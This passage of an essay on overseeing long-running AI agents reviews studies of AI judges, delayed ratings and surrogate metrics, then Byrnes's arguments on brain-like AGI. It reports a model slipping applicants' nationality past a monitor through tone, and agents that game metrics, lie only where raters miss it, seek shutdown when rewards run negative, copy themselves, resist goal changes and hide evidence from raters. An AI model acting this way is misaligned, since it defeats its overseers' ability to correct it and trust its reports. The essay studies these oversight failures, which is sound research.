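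The overseer also cannot assume that the text reveals the agent's reasons. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still did not mention it and conveyed it through tone instead, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject.

### Can people or models pick the better plan?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts to read about two research ideas and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22, about as often as a coin toss. They often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. An agent that learned from such approval would have a reason to add equations to its plans.

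Language models without special training also did about as well as chance. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, a system based on GPT-4.1 got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585. It was right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models. Training on past outcomes improved predictions, as it did on Taste-Bench.

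Newer models can do this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82 percent of the time, and its forecasts accounted for 49 percent of the variation in results. If forecasts and results follow a bell curve, the model would pick the better of two changes about 75 percent of the time.

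The researchers had asked that half of the changes make the score worse, which may have made it easier to guess whether a change would improve or worsen the score. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 94 percent of the variation on one task and 39 percent on another. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about the same ideas. This is encouraging if the same model will both write and judge plans, although training a model to win approval could change this result.

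These experiments made small changes to existing programs and measured the results soon afterward. Human behavior seems harder to predict. For *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from a company that sells an AI judge, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 specialists which of two versions of a web page had won a test with real customers. They did no better than chance, but they agreed with one another so often that their 15 opinions provided only about as much information as two independent ones. An overseer who asks more experts may therefore become more confident in a plan without becoming more accurate.

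People can sometimes tell which plans they are able to judge. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the results of natural science experiments only about 20 percent of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. Models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time, and their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. A human overseer could approve or reject only the plans that seem predictable, but would have to wait for real results on the others. Rewarding the agent for those results could bring back the multi-step schemes that MONA was designed to prevent.

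## Judging long records and waiting for real outcomes

Nobody can tell whether some plans will work until the results are in. A rater who judges an agent by results needs a record of what it did, and that record may be far too long to watch. The rater may also have to wait months for the results.

Checking a record carefully can take much longer than playing it back. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators record themselves doing computer tasks and check the recordings. The recordings averaged about 12 minutes, and checking each one took a little over three hours. At that rate, checking the work of an agent that runs 2,000 hours a year would take about 32,000 hours, or 16 people working full time. These annotators were preparing a test for AI judges and probably took more care than an ordinary rater would, but just watching the 2,000 hours would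 still take one person a working year.

### Three ways to shorten the job

The simplest solution is selection, which means showing the rater only some moments. Suppose one hour decides how the year turns out, and the rater watches 20 of the 2,000 hours. If a program picks the 20 hours at random, the rater has a 1 percent chance of seeing the one that matters. The program can improve the odds by picking hours in which the agent signed contracts or moved money. But training on these ratings puts no pressure on the agent to behave well in the hours the program never picks.

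A summary covers the whole record but leaves out detail. If the agent produces 100,000 words of logs a day, a year's logs contain 36.5 million words. Five rounds of summarizing, each cutting the text to a tenth of its length, reduce them to 365 words. If an important detail has an 80 percent chance of surviving each round, it has about a 33 percent chance of reaching the rater.

The rater can also divide the question among AI assistants. One might list every contract the agent signed, another might group the year's complaints by cause, and another might compare the accounts with the bank statements. The rater then judges the agent's year from their reports. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a way to train such assistants, called recursive reward modeling. People first train AI systems on small tasks that people can judge without help. Those systems then help people judge larger tasks,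 and people use the new judgments to train the next systems.

### Judging summaries of unread books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this on books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarized them. The program then joined several summaries for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

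At each level, people compared two summaries of the same text, and a reward model learned from their choices. They judged the summaries only against the text the model had received, which at higher levels consisted of earlier summaries, so nobody had to read a whole book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per answer.

The researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write their own summaries and rate the model's. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 a little over 5 percent of the time and 5 out of 7 a little over 15 percent of the time, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because they contained the errors from every level. A rater at a high level can't catch most of those errors, because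 a summary that accurately reflects a wrong lower-level summary looks correct.

Some of the errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with clues in a mystery that become important only later, and with resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The same could happen with a company's records. If a billing error annoys one customer a week, it may never appear in a weekly summary, even though the company eventually loses 50 customers over it. An assistant that searches the whole year for billing complaints would find the pattern, but someone has to think to ask for that search.

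The training method also had a limited horizon. It treated each summary as a separate task and, as with MONA, rewarded each decision only for how good it looked at the time. No reward passed from one level to another, so the model was rewarded for describing a passage well even if it left out details needed for the summary of the whole book.

### AI judges that compare whole runs

AI judges can read in minutes what would take a person hours, so developers increasingly use them for long records. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that use software tools. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. The tasks involve making plans, recovering from errors, refusing harmful requests and recognizing when no available tool can help.

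About 70 percent of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models, and the rest contain errors the researchers introduced on purpose. A panel of AI judges decided which run in each pair was better. Two people independently compared 291 of the pairs and mostly agreed with each other.

The researchers tested 21 judges and reward models. The best, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70 percent accuracy across seven categories, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy varied widely by task. For example, GPT-5 was right on 85 percent of the pairs about refusing harmful requests but only 46 percent of the hardest planning tasks with several user requests.

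Accuracy was fairly stable when the input was shorter than 4,000 tokens. It fell sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges that read both runs together lost the most accuracy because reading both doubles the input. But the result for the longest inputs must come from few pairs, since the longest single run had about 30,000 tokens and the average run in every category had fewer than 7,000.

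Measuring length by the number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns in the run | AI judges that compare two runs | Reward models that score one run at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The AI judges did better on runs of more than 30 turns than on the shortest ones, while the reward models fell almost to chance. So the amount of text seems to hinder the AI judges more than the number of steps.

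The judges had both runs in full, so their mistakes came from drawing the wrong conclusions. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that completed the original request. Judges also rewarded unnecessary tool calls and treated repeating a failed call without changes as a real attempt to fix the problem, so an agent trained on their verdicts could learn to do both. In long conversations, they often overlooked a harmful action at the end if the agent had been helpful until then.

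Even so, a judge with 70 percent accuracy can be useful. The researchers had an agent attempt each task in another benchmark four times, then had a judge choose one attempt. Choosing at random gave a score of 49.3, using Qwen-Plus as the judge gave 55.1, and always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain.

### Finding the decisive moment in a recording

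*AgentHorizon* tests whether a judge can tell when an agent did nearly, but not exactly, what the user asked. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. In one case, a logo had to include a triangle, but the annotator drew a pentagon and then colored and exported the logo as requested. Swapping the instructions within a pair turns two successful recordings into two failures that still look like finished work. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures.

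Some judges received the whole record at once, with reduced screenshots. Others worked as agents, reading a log of the actions and opening the screenshots they chose. The table shows results for the harder part of the benchmark, the cases that three other models most often got wrong. The last column is the average of the two before it, so guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Access to the record | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Average |
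|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Chose what to open | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole record at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Chose what to open | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Chose what to open | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Whole record at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Choosing what to open helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Qwen, although the two setups also differed in other ways. The models would also make different errors if developers used them to select training examples. Qwen, given the whole record, would let through more than a third of the failures. GPT-5.5 would let through only a tenth but would discard more than a quarter of the good work.

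A typical record had 121 screenshots, and GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 per record. Gemma 4 31B opened only one and did slightly worse than guessing. Looking at the end result is not enough, since a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49 percent. A judge that saw the instruction and the action log but no screenshots scored 58 percent.

Even when a recording contains the evidence, a judge has to decide whether it matters. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording that included an unrequested post to a staff-wide channel. It rejected another because it thought some files had been copied to the wrong folder, although reviewers had accepted the work. GPT-5.5 correctly identified only 24 percent of harmful side effects, compared with 78 percent of cases where the main goal was missed, though it may have rejected some of the other side-effect cases under a different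 label. This weakness is worrying for long projects because harm that appears months later may start as a side effect of a task the agent otherwise completed correctly.

All the judges in the table came out by April 2026, so newer ones may do better. The recordings also show people making near misses rather than the loops and gradual drift common in agents' failures.

The longest recording has 358 steps, about three times as many as the typical one, and would last about 35 minutes at the average pace. Lù and colleagues don't report accuracy by length, but length does not explain why some cases were harder, since the median was 122 steps in the harder part and 118 in the easier part. A year of full-time work is more than 3,000 times as long as the longest recording, and no result here shows how accurately a judge would assess it. The recordings also end when the task does, so even a perfect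 judge would not learn what happened afterward.

### Rating advice again later

The direct way to include later consequences is to ask the rater again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes this for advice from language models and introduces BITE, a browser extension that collects both ratings. After a conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping, BITE asks the user to rate the answer. It then checks the user's Gmail account for a related email, such as a hotel booking. When one arrives, BITE shows the user the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

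Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Most conversations were about homework. The table shows how many of the 71 ratings changed.

| Quality rated | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |

One participant confidently repeated a chatbot's answer about a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. An immediate rating could not have reflected that discovery. Still, the overall pattern is weak evidence. The researchers tested five qualities and only the change in trust was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.045. With five tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. The 71 pairs of ratings also came from just eight people.

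The email is only a sign that the user may have acted on the advice, and a later rating is still an opinion. Someone who follows good advice and has bad luck may rate it lower. In 44 hours, a user can find out that a recipe doesn't work, but not that a career move was a mistake. The researchers also did not train a model on the second ratings, so the study doesn't show whether training on them would produce better advice.

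### What a long wait costs

Suppose raters judge an agent's decisions six months after it makes them. If developers waited for those ratings before each update, they could update the agent twice a year. If they updated it every week instead, each rating would apply to a policy that was already 26 updates old.

Old ratings still contain information, but less of it as the policy changes. A standard correction gives each old record a weight equal to the probability that the new policy would have produced it, divided by the probability under the old one. Suppose a record contains 100 choices between two options. The old policy picked each option half the time, and the new one picks the first option 60 percent of the time. For one choice, the average squared weight is

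0.5 × (0.6 / 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.4 / 0.5)² = 1.04

Over 100 independent choices, the number of useful records shrinks by a factor of roughly 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 1,000 old records provide about as much information as 20 new ones. A modest change in each decision can therefore make most of the old data useless for judging the new policy as a whole.

There are also few results to learn from. Suppose the current policy reaches a six-month goal half the time and a new one would reach it 60 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably takes nearly 400 results from each policy. One company produces two separate six-month results a year, so the comparison would take about 400 years. Measuring the past six months every day would not help much, because two periods that start a day apart share all but one of their days.

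With 100 similar companies, the comparison would take about four years. Half should use one policy while the other half use the other, so that a recession affects both groups equally. But the developers would have to leave both policies unchanged throughout.

Online platforms face a milder version of this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities about how to predict long-term effects from short experiments. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the platforms care about results over quarters or years. In longer experiments, engineers often keep improving the feature they are testing, so the final result reflects a series of versions and may not show how well the latest one works.

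### Using early measures in place of late outcomes

Economists can estimate late effects sooner by combining several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues describe this method in *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first released in November 2019). The early measures are called surrogates because they stand in for an outcome that hasn't been observed yet. Doctors do something similar when they use a tumor's size to judge a cancer drug before they know how long patients will live.

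Let Y be the late outcome, S the early measures, and X what was known beforehand, such as a customer's size. The method needs past cases in which both S and Y are known. From these it computes

index(S, X) = average Y in past cases with the same S and X

In a new experiment, researchers can then estimate the effect on Y without waiting:

estimated effect = average index with the new policy − average index with the old policy

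Suppose an agent handles a company's orders, and past records show that

yearly profit per customer = $100 + $20 × first-month orders − $30 × first-month complaints

A new policy raises first-month orders by 0.5 per customer and complaints by 0.1. The estimated effect, available after one month, is 0.5 × $20 − 0.1 × $30 = $7 per customer per year. Like a rater's forecast at the end of a clip, the index predicts a later outcome from early evidence, but it is fitted to what happened in earlier cases.

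The estimate is right under three conditions:

- Unconfoundedness: chance decides which customers get the new policy, or X accounts for any relevant differences between the groups.
- Surrogacy: once we know S and X, knowing which policy a customer had tells us nothing more about Y. The early measures must carry the policy's whole effect.
- Comparability: S and X predict Y in the same way in the past cases and in the new experiment.

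Suppose the new policy also moves customers to a contract that they come to resent at renewal time, which costs the company $12 per customer. This loss doesn't appear in the first month's orders or complaints. The true effect is $7 − $12 = −$5, but the index still shows a gain of $7. Surrogacy fails because two customers with the same first month have different prospects if they were under different policies. Adding contract terms to the early measures would help, but only if past cases show what such contracts lead to.

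Researchers can't test surrogacy until the late outcomes are known, so they test it on old experiments. Athey and colleagues used a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, that began in the 1980s. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's later results and built an index using data from three other places in California. With Riverside data from only the first year and a half, the index gave an estimate close to the real nine-year effect. The estimate was also more precise, with a standard error 35 percent smaller, because it left out random variation in the later years.

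Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the method at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. Conclusions from an index based on 14 days of data matched the real results after 63 days about 95 percent of the time. But of the changes that the 63-day results supported launching, the index identified only 79 or 65 percent, depending on the analysis. So the 95 percent probably includes many cases in which neither measurement found a clear effect.

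Hidden causes can also bias an index. People with a lot of free time tend to use a service more in their first week and still use it a year later. The index may then count the effect of free time as an effect of early use. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), failing to correct for such causes makes estimates too high. A change can even increase early use while reducing the number of people who stay, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops another version of the method to deal with hidden causes.

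Sigerson and colleagues report that the experts generally preferred to learn the link between early and late effects from past randomized experiments. But this requires at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index, and few platforms have that many. With outcomes measured at six months, collecting enough experiments would take a long time.

### When the agent learns to move the measure

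Most experts at the workshop thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. The exceptions they listed include changes to content quality, pricing, and games that get more money from their players. When Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar content for some users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube showed fewer trashy videos, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

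An agent trained to raise an early measure would probably run into such exceptions more often. People usually propose a change because they have reason to think it will help, whereas training strengthens any behavior that raises the measure.

One expert described how this could happen with notifications. Suppose 30 percent of new users come back on day 7. Of those, 60 percent are still active on day 60, compared with 20 percent of the others. An index based on these figures treats coming back on day 7 as a sign of lasting interest. The agent then learns to send everyone a notification on day 7, and 80 percent come back. If the notification doesn't change anyone's interest in the service, the results are as follows:

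| | Back on day 7 | Index's prediction for day 60 | Active on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notification | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Notification on day 7 | 80% | 52% | 32% |

The index was accurate until the agent acted on it. Among people who come back after a notification, only 35 percent stay, because most of them would not have come back without it. The surrogacy assumption now fails, and collecting more data from before the notifications would not reveal the problem.

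Athey and colleagues give a similar example. If clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, an index based on clicks will overrate clickbait. They recommend combining clicks with other measures, such as time spent on the website. This helps evaluate a given advertisement, but an agent that keeps learning could find ways to raise both measures without selling more.

Even so, training on a surrogate index can work better than training on early results alone. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for increasing revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on a surrogate index outperformed the existing policy, while one trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform it. But an agent that is updated every week would have far more opportunities to exploit the index's errors.

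Developers can limit the damage by continuing to measure late outcomes for some users and refitting the index as results arrive. For the notifications, the first correction would come after about two months. With a six-month outcome and weekly updates, developers would update the agent about 26 times using the faulty index before the first late result revealed the problem.

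## An agent that learns for years from such judgments

The developers in the last example could stop, wait for late results and refit their index. But a brain-like AGI would have no separate training phase to return to. It would keep learning while it ran the company, and each rating would change what it wanted from then on.

Such an agent could have a reward model, fitted to comparisons of two-second clips, that plays the role hunger and pain play in people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI, has argued in detail about where the agent's long-term goals would come from and why ratings of its behavior would probably give it bad ones. Nobody has built an agent like this, so Byrnes relies on theory, analogies with people and experience with simpler systems.

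### How the agent would value a plan

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) classifies brain-like AGI as a kind of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. The agent learns a model of how the world works and uses it to imagine the results of its plans. Its actor proposes plans, and its critic estimates their value.

In Byrnes's picture of the brain, a learning system builds a world model and generates thoughts, including plans. A steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the reward. It contains the innate drives that make pain bad and food good for a hungry person, but it has no understanding of careers or contracts. A set of learned predictors connects the two systems by assigning a value to each thought as the person thinks it.

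When a reward arrives, the predictors learn to assign more value to whatever the person is thinking about at that moment. The first bite of a new kind of cake tastes sweet, so the idea of eating that cake gains value. When the idea comes up again as part of a plan to visit the bakery, the plan immediately seems attractive. The person doesn't have to add up discounted future rewards, and Byrnes doubts that brains ever do.

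A person can also expect a reward without wanting it. Someone who has never taken cocaine may know that it would feel intense and still not want it, because the predictors learn from experience and hardly at all from reading. Similarly, a brain-like agent would judge a plan by its current values, which can differ from the ratings it expects to receive.

### Long plans from short-sighted drives

The case for hope is that human drives are short-sighted too:

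- Innate drives respond to what is happening now, not to the size of a future pension.
- Ideas that regularly come with reward gain a value of their own.
- A plan gets its value from the ideas it contains, even if they concern events decades away.
- People do save money, study for years and raise children.

If all this carries over to AI, a reward that covers a few seconds can produce an agent that plans for decades. In a reply to a comment on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes mentions a ten-year-old son with a 30-year career plan. The plan is three times as long as the boy has been alive, so its length can't come from how long he has been experiencing rewards.

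A world model also makes it easier to learn from late losses. In the earlier example of the support cut, an agent without one had to go through the loss many times. An agent with a good world model can predict that customers will leave, assign that outcome a low value, and drop the plan without trying it. This strengthens the case for judging the parts of a trajectory, because raters only have to value the loss itself correctly.

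The comparison with people is less secure. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that people's long-term plans usually feel good from the start. Someone saving for a car feels proud of the plan today, and tells friends about it or imagines telling them. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor 15 years later gets a similar feeling. Byrnes calls the drive behind this feeling approval reward and thinks it probably fires thousands of times a day, even when nobody is watching, because it responds to a person's own thoughts.

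A reward model that receives only clips has no access to the agent's thoughts. We therefore can't infer from people's savings and careers how far ahead an agent without approval reward would plan. Byrnes expects such an agent to plan far ahead anyway, because it would care about future events and look for ways to bring them about. AlphaZero does something like this within a game of chess, but nobody has measured such planning over years in the real world.

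### How gaps in the ratings become gaps in the goals

If the hopeful argument is right, the agent will pursue plans that last for years using values it learned from clips that last seconds. Suppose it has learned the values in the table from its ratings. Raters have seen clips of rising sales and angry customers, but never of a customer who quietly lets a contract expire.

| Event the agent can imagine | Value the agent has learned | Worth to the owner |
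|---|---|---|
| Sales rise | 3 | 3 |
| Customers complain | −4 | −4 |
| Customers quietly leave | 0 | −10 |

The agent considers a three-year plan to sign customers to long contracts, cut support, and make it difficult to complain. It correctly predicts that sales will rise, few customers will complain, and the customers will leave when their contracts expire. It values the plan at 3, while the owner would value it at −7.

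An agent with a seven-second horizon could not have come up with this plan. The further ahead an agent can plan, the more ways it has to get what the ratings reward while sacrificing what they leave out. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent drugs people to make sure they are happy, because it values human happiness.

If raters see the customers leave in one clip and prefer the other, the agent attaches a negative value to the idea of customers leaving. It will then give a lower value to every plan in which it predicts they will leave, so one correction can improve many plans. But the correction comes after three years, and only if someone shows the raters the clip in which the customers leave.

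### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in reinforcement learning are behaviorist, including those learned from comparisons of clips. Byrnes argues that under such rewards, a penalty for lying is no different from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that a capable agent will learn only to avoid getting caught.

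Suppose an agent tells 100 lies and raters spot 90 of them. A lie they spot earns 5 points less than an honest answer, and a lie they miss earns 1 point more. On average, a lie earns 4.4 points less. An agent that predicts −4.4 for every lie has a mean squared error of 3.24. An agent that predicts −5 for the lies raters will spot and +1 for the others has an error of 0, so learning favors the more precise prediction. The second agent tells only the lies it expects raters to miss.

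The result depends on whether the agent can tell in advance which lies raters will miss. If it can't, its best prediction for any lie is −4.4, so it stops lying altogether. Byrnes expects agents to get better at predicting which lies will be missed as they become more capable.

Byrnes doubts that learning would settle on "don't lie" just because it is the simpler rule, since reinforcement learning already copes with such exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. Developers could also set honeypots, which are traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes thinks they are useful as tests but would not change the agent's goals. Similarly, a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open.

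Some experimental evidence supports the narrower claim that training can teach an agent to break rules in ways its monitors miss. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model learned to pass on applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, and an AI monitor rarely noticed. Byrnes also expects an agent that gets away with small things to start wanting large ones, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gain money and power. The support for this step is mostly an analogy with a child who enjoys climbing on a playground and then dreams of going to outer space.

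Lies are harder to spot in short clips. If the agent writes in a chat that an order shipped yesterday, a two-second clip looks the same whether or not that's true, so no rater can spot the lie from the clip. With the numbers above, once raters spot fewer than one lie in six, lying brings more reward on average than honesty, and even an agent that can't predict which lies they will miss learns to lie. Showing the shipping record next to the clip would solve this case, but someone would have to know which record to show.

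### Why Byrnes expects human feedback to fail

Developers train chatbots on human ratings, and this hasn't made the chatbots plot to seize power. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains that a language model first learns to imitate human writing, and that training on ratings then makes some of its existing behaviors more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without it, the model ends up producing text that the reward model overrates, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over, which is useless but harmless.

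A brain-like agent would have to learn all of its behavior from reward instead of starting by imitating people, so developers couldn't keep the reward's influence weak. A strong planner that found an error in the reward model would competently pursue a strange goal instead of printing nonsense. Byrnes also considers a penalty for unfamiliar behavior, but thinks it would prevent the agent from having new ideas.

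The contrast with language models is less sharp than it was. In mid-2025, Byrnes roughly guessed that imitation accounted for 99 percent of their competent behavior. A commenter on his 2026 essay pointed out that developers now rely increasingly on reinforcement learning. By Byrnes's reasoning, this shift makes language models more dangerous, because less of their behavior comes from imitating people.

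### Replies from the optimists

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. In a 2025 book chapter, they propose combining measurements from the world into a reward and using users' feedback to adjust the combination over time. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

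For long-run behavior, this has an advantage over clips, because no rater has to foresee a late result such as someone's heart rate after six months. Byrnes objects that a capable agent could force the user to exercise or strap the step counter to a paint-shaking machine. In Byrnes's view, using feedback to choose among such rewards can't help if they all lead to disaster.

One reader of this critique replied that human feedback would fix these examples, because the agent is too weak to force anyone to approve while its values are forming, and people would punish it for trying. The reader was more worried about values that fit all the feedback but turn out to be strange in new situations. Byrnes answered that a capable agent goes beyond its early lessons, just as a chess program that first learns not to lose its queen can later learn when to sacrifice it.

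Another reader argued that checking work is often easier than doing it and that learned classifiers, such as spam filters, are hard to fool in practice. Byrnes did not think the success of these classifiers was evidence about an agent that hides its intentions, because developers improved the classifiers by finding and fixing failures they could see.

One commenter replied to Byrnes's essay on behaviorist rewards that a reward covers only what an agent did over a limited period, which is currently short, so scheming should appeal to the agent only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes agreed that this limits current systems, but used the example of the boy's career plan to argue that it does not limit an agent that judges imagined futures. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or even ten, because many of the most valuable tasks are hard to break into short pieces.

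The same critic also argued that AI assistants who help raters only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. In the example of the 100 lies, this means keeping the agent from predicting which ten the raters will miss. Byrnes accepts that assistants might make the agent slower to start scheming, but still expects their mistakes to teach it the wrong lesson. The two sides therefore disagree about how well an agent can predict what its overseers will miss, which researchers could measure.

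Another proposal in those comments is to subtract five standard deviations of uncertainty from the reward to make it cautious. Suppose three reward models score an unfamiliar plan at 9, 2 and 1. The average is 4 and the standard deviation about 3.6, so the cautious score is about −14. For a familiar plan with scores of 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, the cautious score is 2.6. This penalty shrinks as the agent finds safe ways to learn more, unlike a fixed penalty for unfamiliar behavior. But it can't guard against a harm that all the raters missed, because the models' scores would then be wrong but close together.

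Byrnes himself hopes for a reward that, like approval reward, responds to the agent's thoughts. A commenter objected that the agent could learn to fool this reward as well. Byrnes partly agreed and doesn't claim to have a design that works.

### A life without episodes

A lifelong learner never reaches an end, so no one can compare whole trajectories. The 2017 Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues came close to this in one respect. The agents weren't told when they had lost a life or when a game had ended, so each experienced one continuous episode. Most still learned to play fairly well. But the games kept restarting, which brought back the same situations, and a company doesn't restart this way.

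Adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the goal of a task that can end early, but it makes no difference in a task that never ends, because the agent receives the constant whatever it does. However, people can shut down even an agent with no set end. If the agent adds up its scores, it gains by staying on when most are positive and by getting someone to turn it off when most are negative. The raters may never have expressed an opinion about whether it should stay on.

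A lifelong learner's behavior also moves away from the clips that raters have judged. The best-measured example is the endless Pong rallies, which occurred when all 5,500 comparisons came from the beginning of training. A program that knew the true score made these comparisons, so human error did not cause the rallies. Early clips probably showed a beginner losing many points and scoring few, so the reward model may have learned more about avoiding losses than about scoring.

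The 2017 comparison schedule would not suit an agent that keeps changing for years. The researchers cut the rate of comparisons by about half each time the total training time doubled. An agent that received 700 comparisons in its second month would receive 700 over the next two months combined, and about 11 a month by its ninth year. This makes sense if behavior settles down, but Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to keep discovering new options and new ways of thinking, so even an agent with good intentions today may become a different agent later.

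Continual learning also corrects mistakes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that when an agent misjudges something new and tries it, the agent learns from the resulting reward. With clips, this works only after raters have judged similar behavior, because until then the reward model's scores are guesses. Byrnes also names two exceptions. Some actions, such as creating another AI, are irreversible, and an agent may avoid the experience that would change its mind, as people avoid addictive drugs. If early ratings taught an agent to stay away from angry customers, it would produce no clips of itself handling them well, so raters could never correct it.

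Judging each clip also becomes harder. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A supervisor who checks one decision in a thousand lacks the knowledge behind that decision and may have to redo most of the project to judge it.

Raters' standards also change over the years, but the longest rating job in 2017 took only about five hours, too short to show this. Suppose that for three years raters prefer fast replies to carefully checked ones 80 percent of the time, and then, after a scandal, only 20 percent of the time. The 2017 program fits its reward model to every comparison it has collected. If ratings continue at the same rate, fast replies are still preferred in 65 percent of the stored comparisons a year after the scandal, and the split is even only after three years. Deleting old comparisons would speed this up, but it would also delete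 the only ratings of rare events.

If the agent's behavior gets worse gradually, comparisons may not reveal it. When both clips in a pair come from the same week, the rater can say which is better but not that both are worse than last year's. The 2017 program also rescaled its rewards to keep their average at zero, so a general decline would not lower the agent's average reward. Pairing new clips with old ones would help, as long as the raters still judged the old ones by last year's standards.

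Developers also have to decide how strongly new ratings should keep changing the agent's goals. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the tradeoff. An agent updated too much learns to exploit flaws in the reward, while one updated too little has goals that depend on accidents of its early experience, and it may apply old ideas badly to new situations.

The agent may not leave that decision to the developers. People often welcome changes in their values, which Byrnes attributes to approval reward. An agent without that drive would want to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal next year if it still has that goal then. The agent with the three-year contracts would have a reason to keep raters from seeing the clip whose rating would change its goals.
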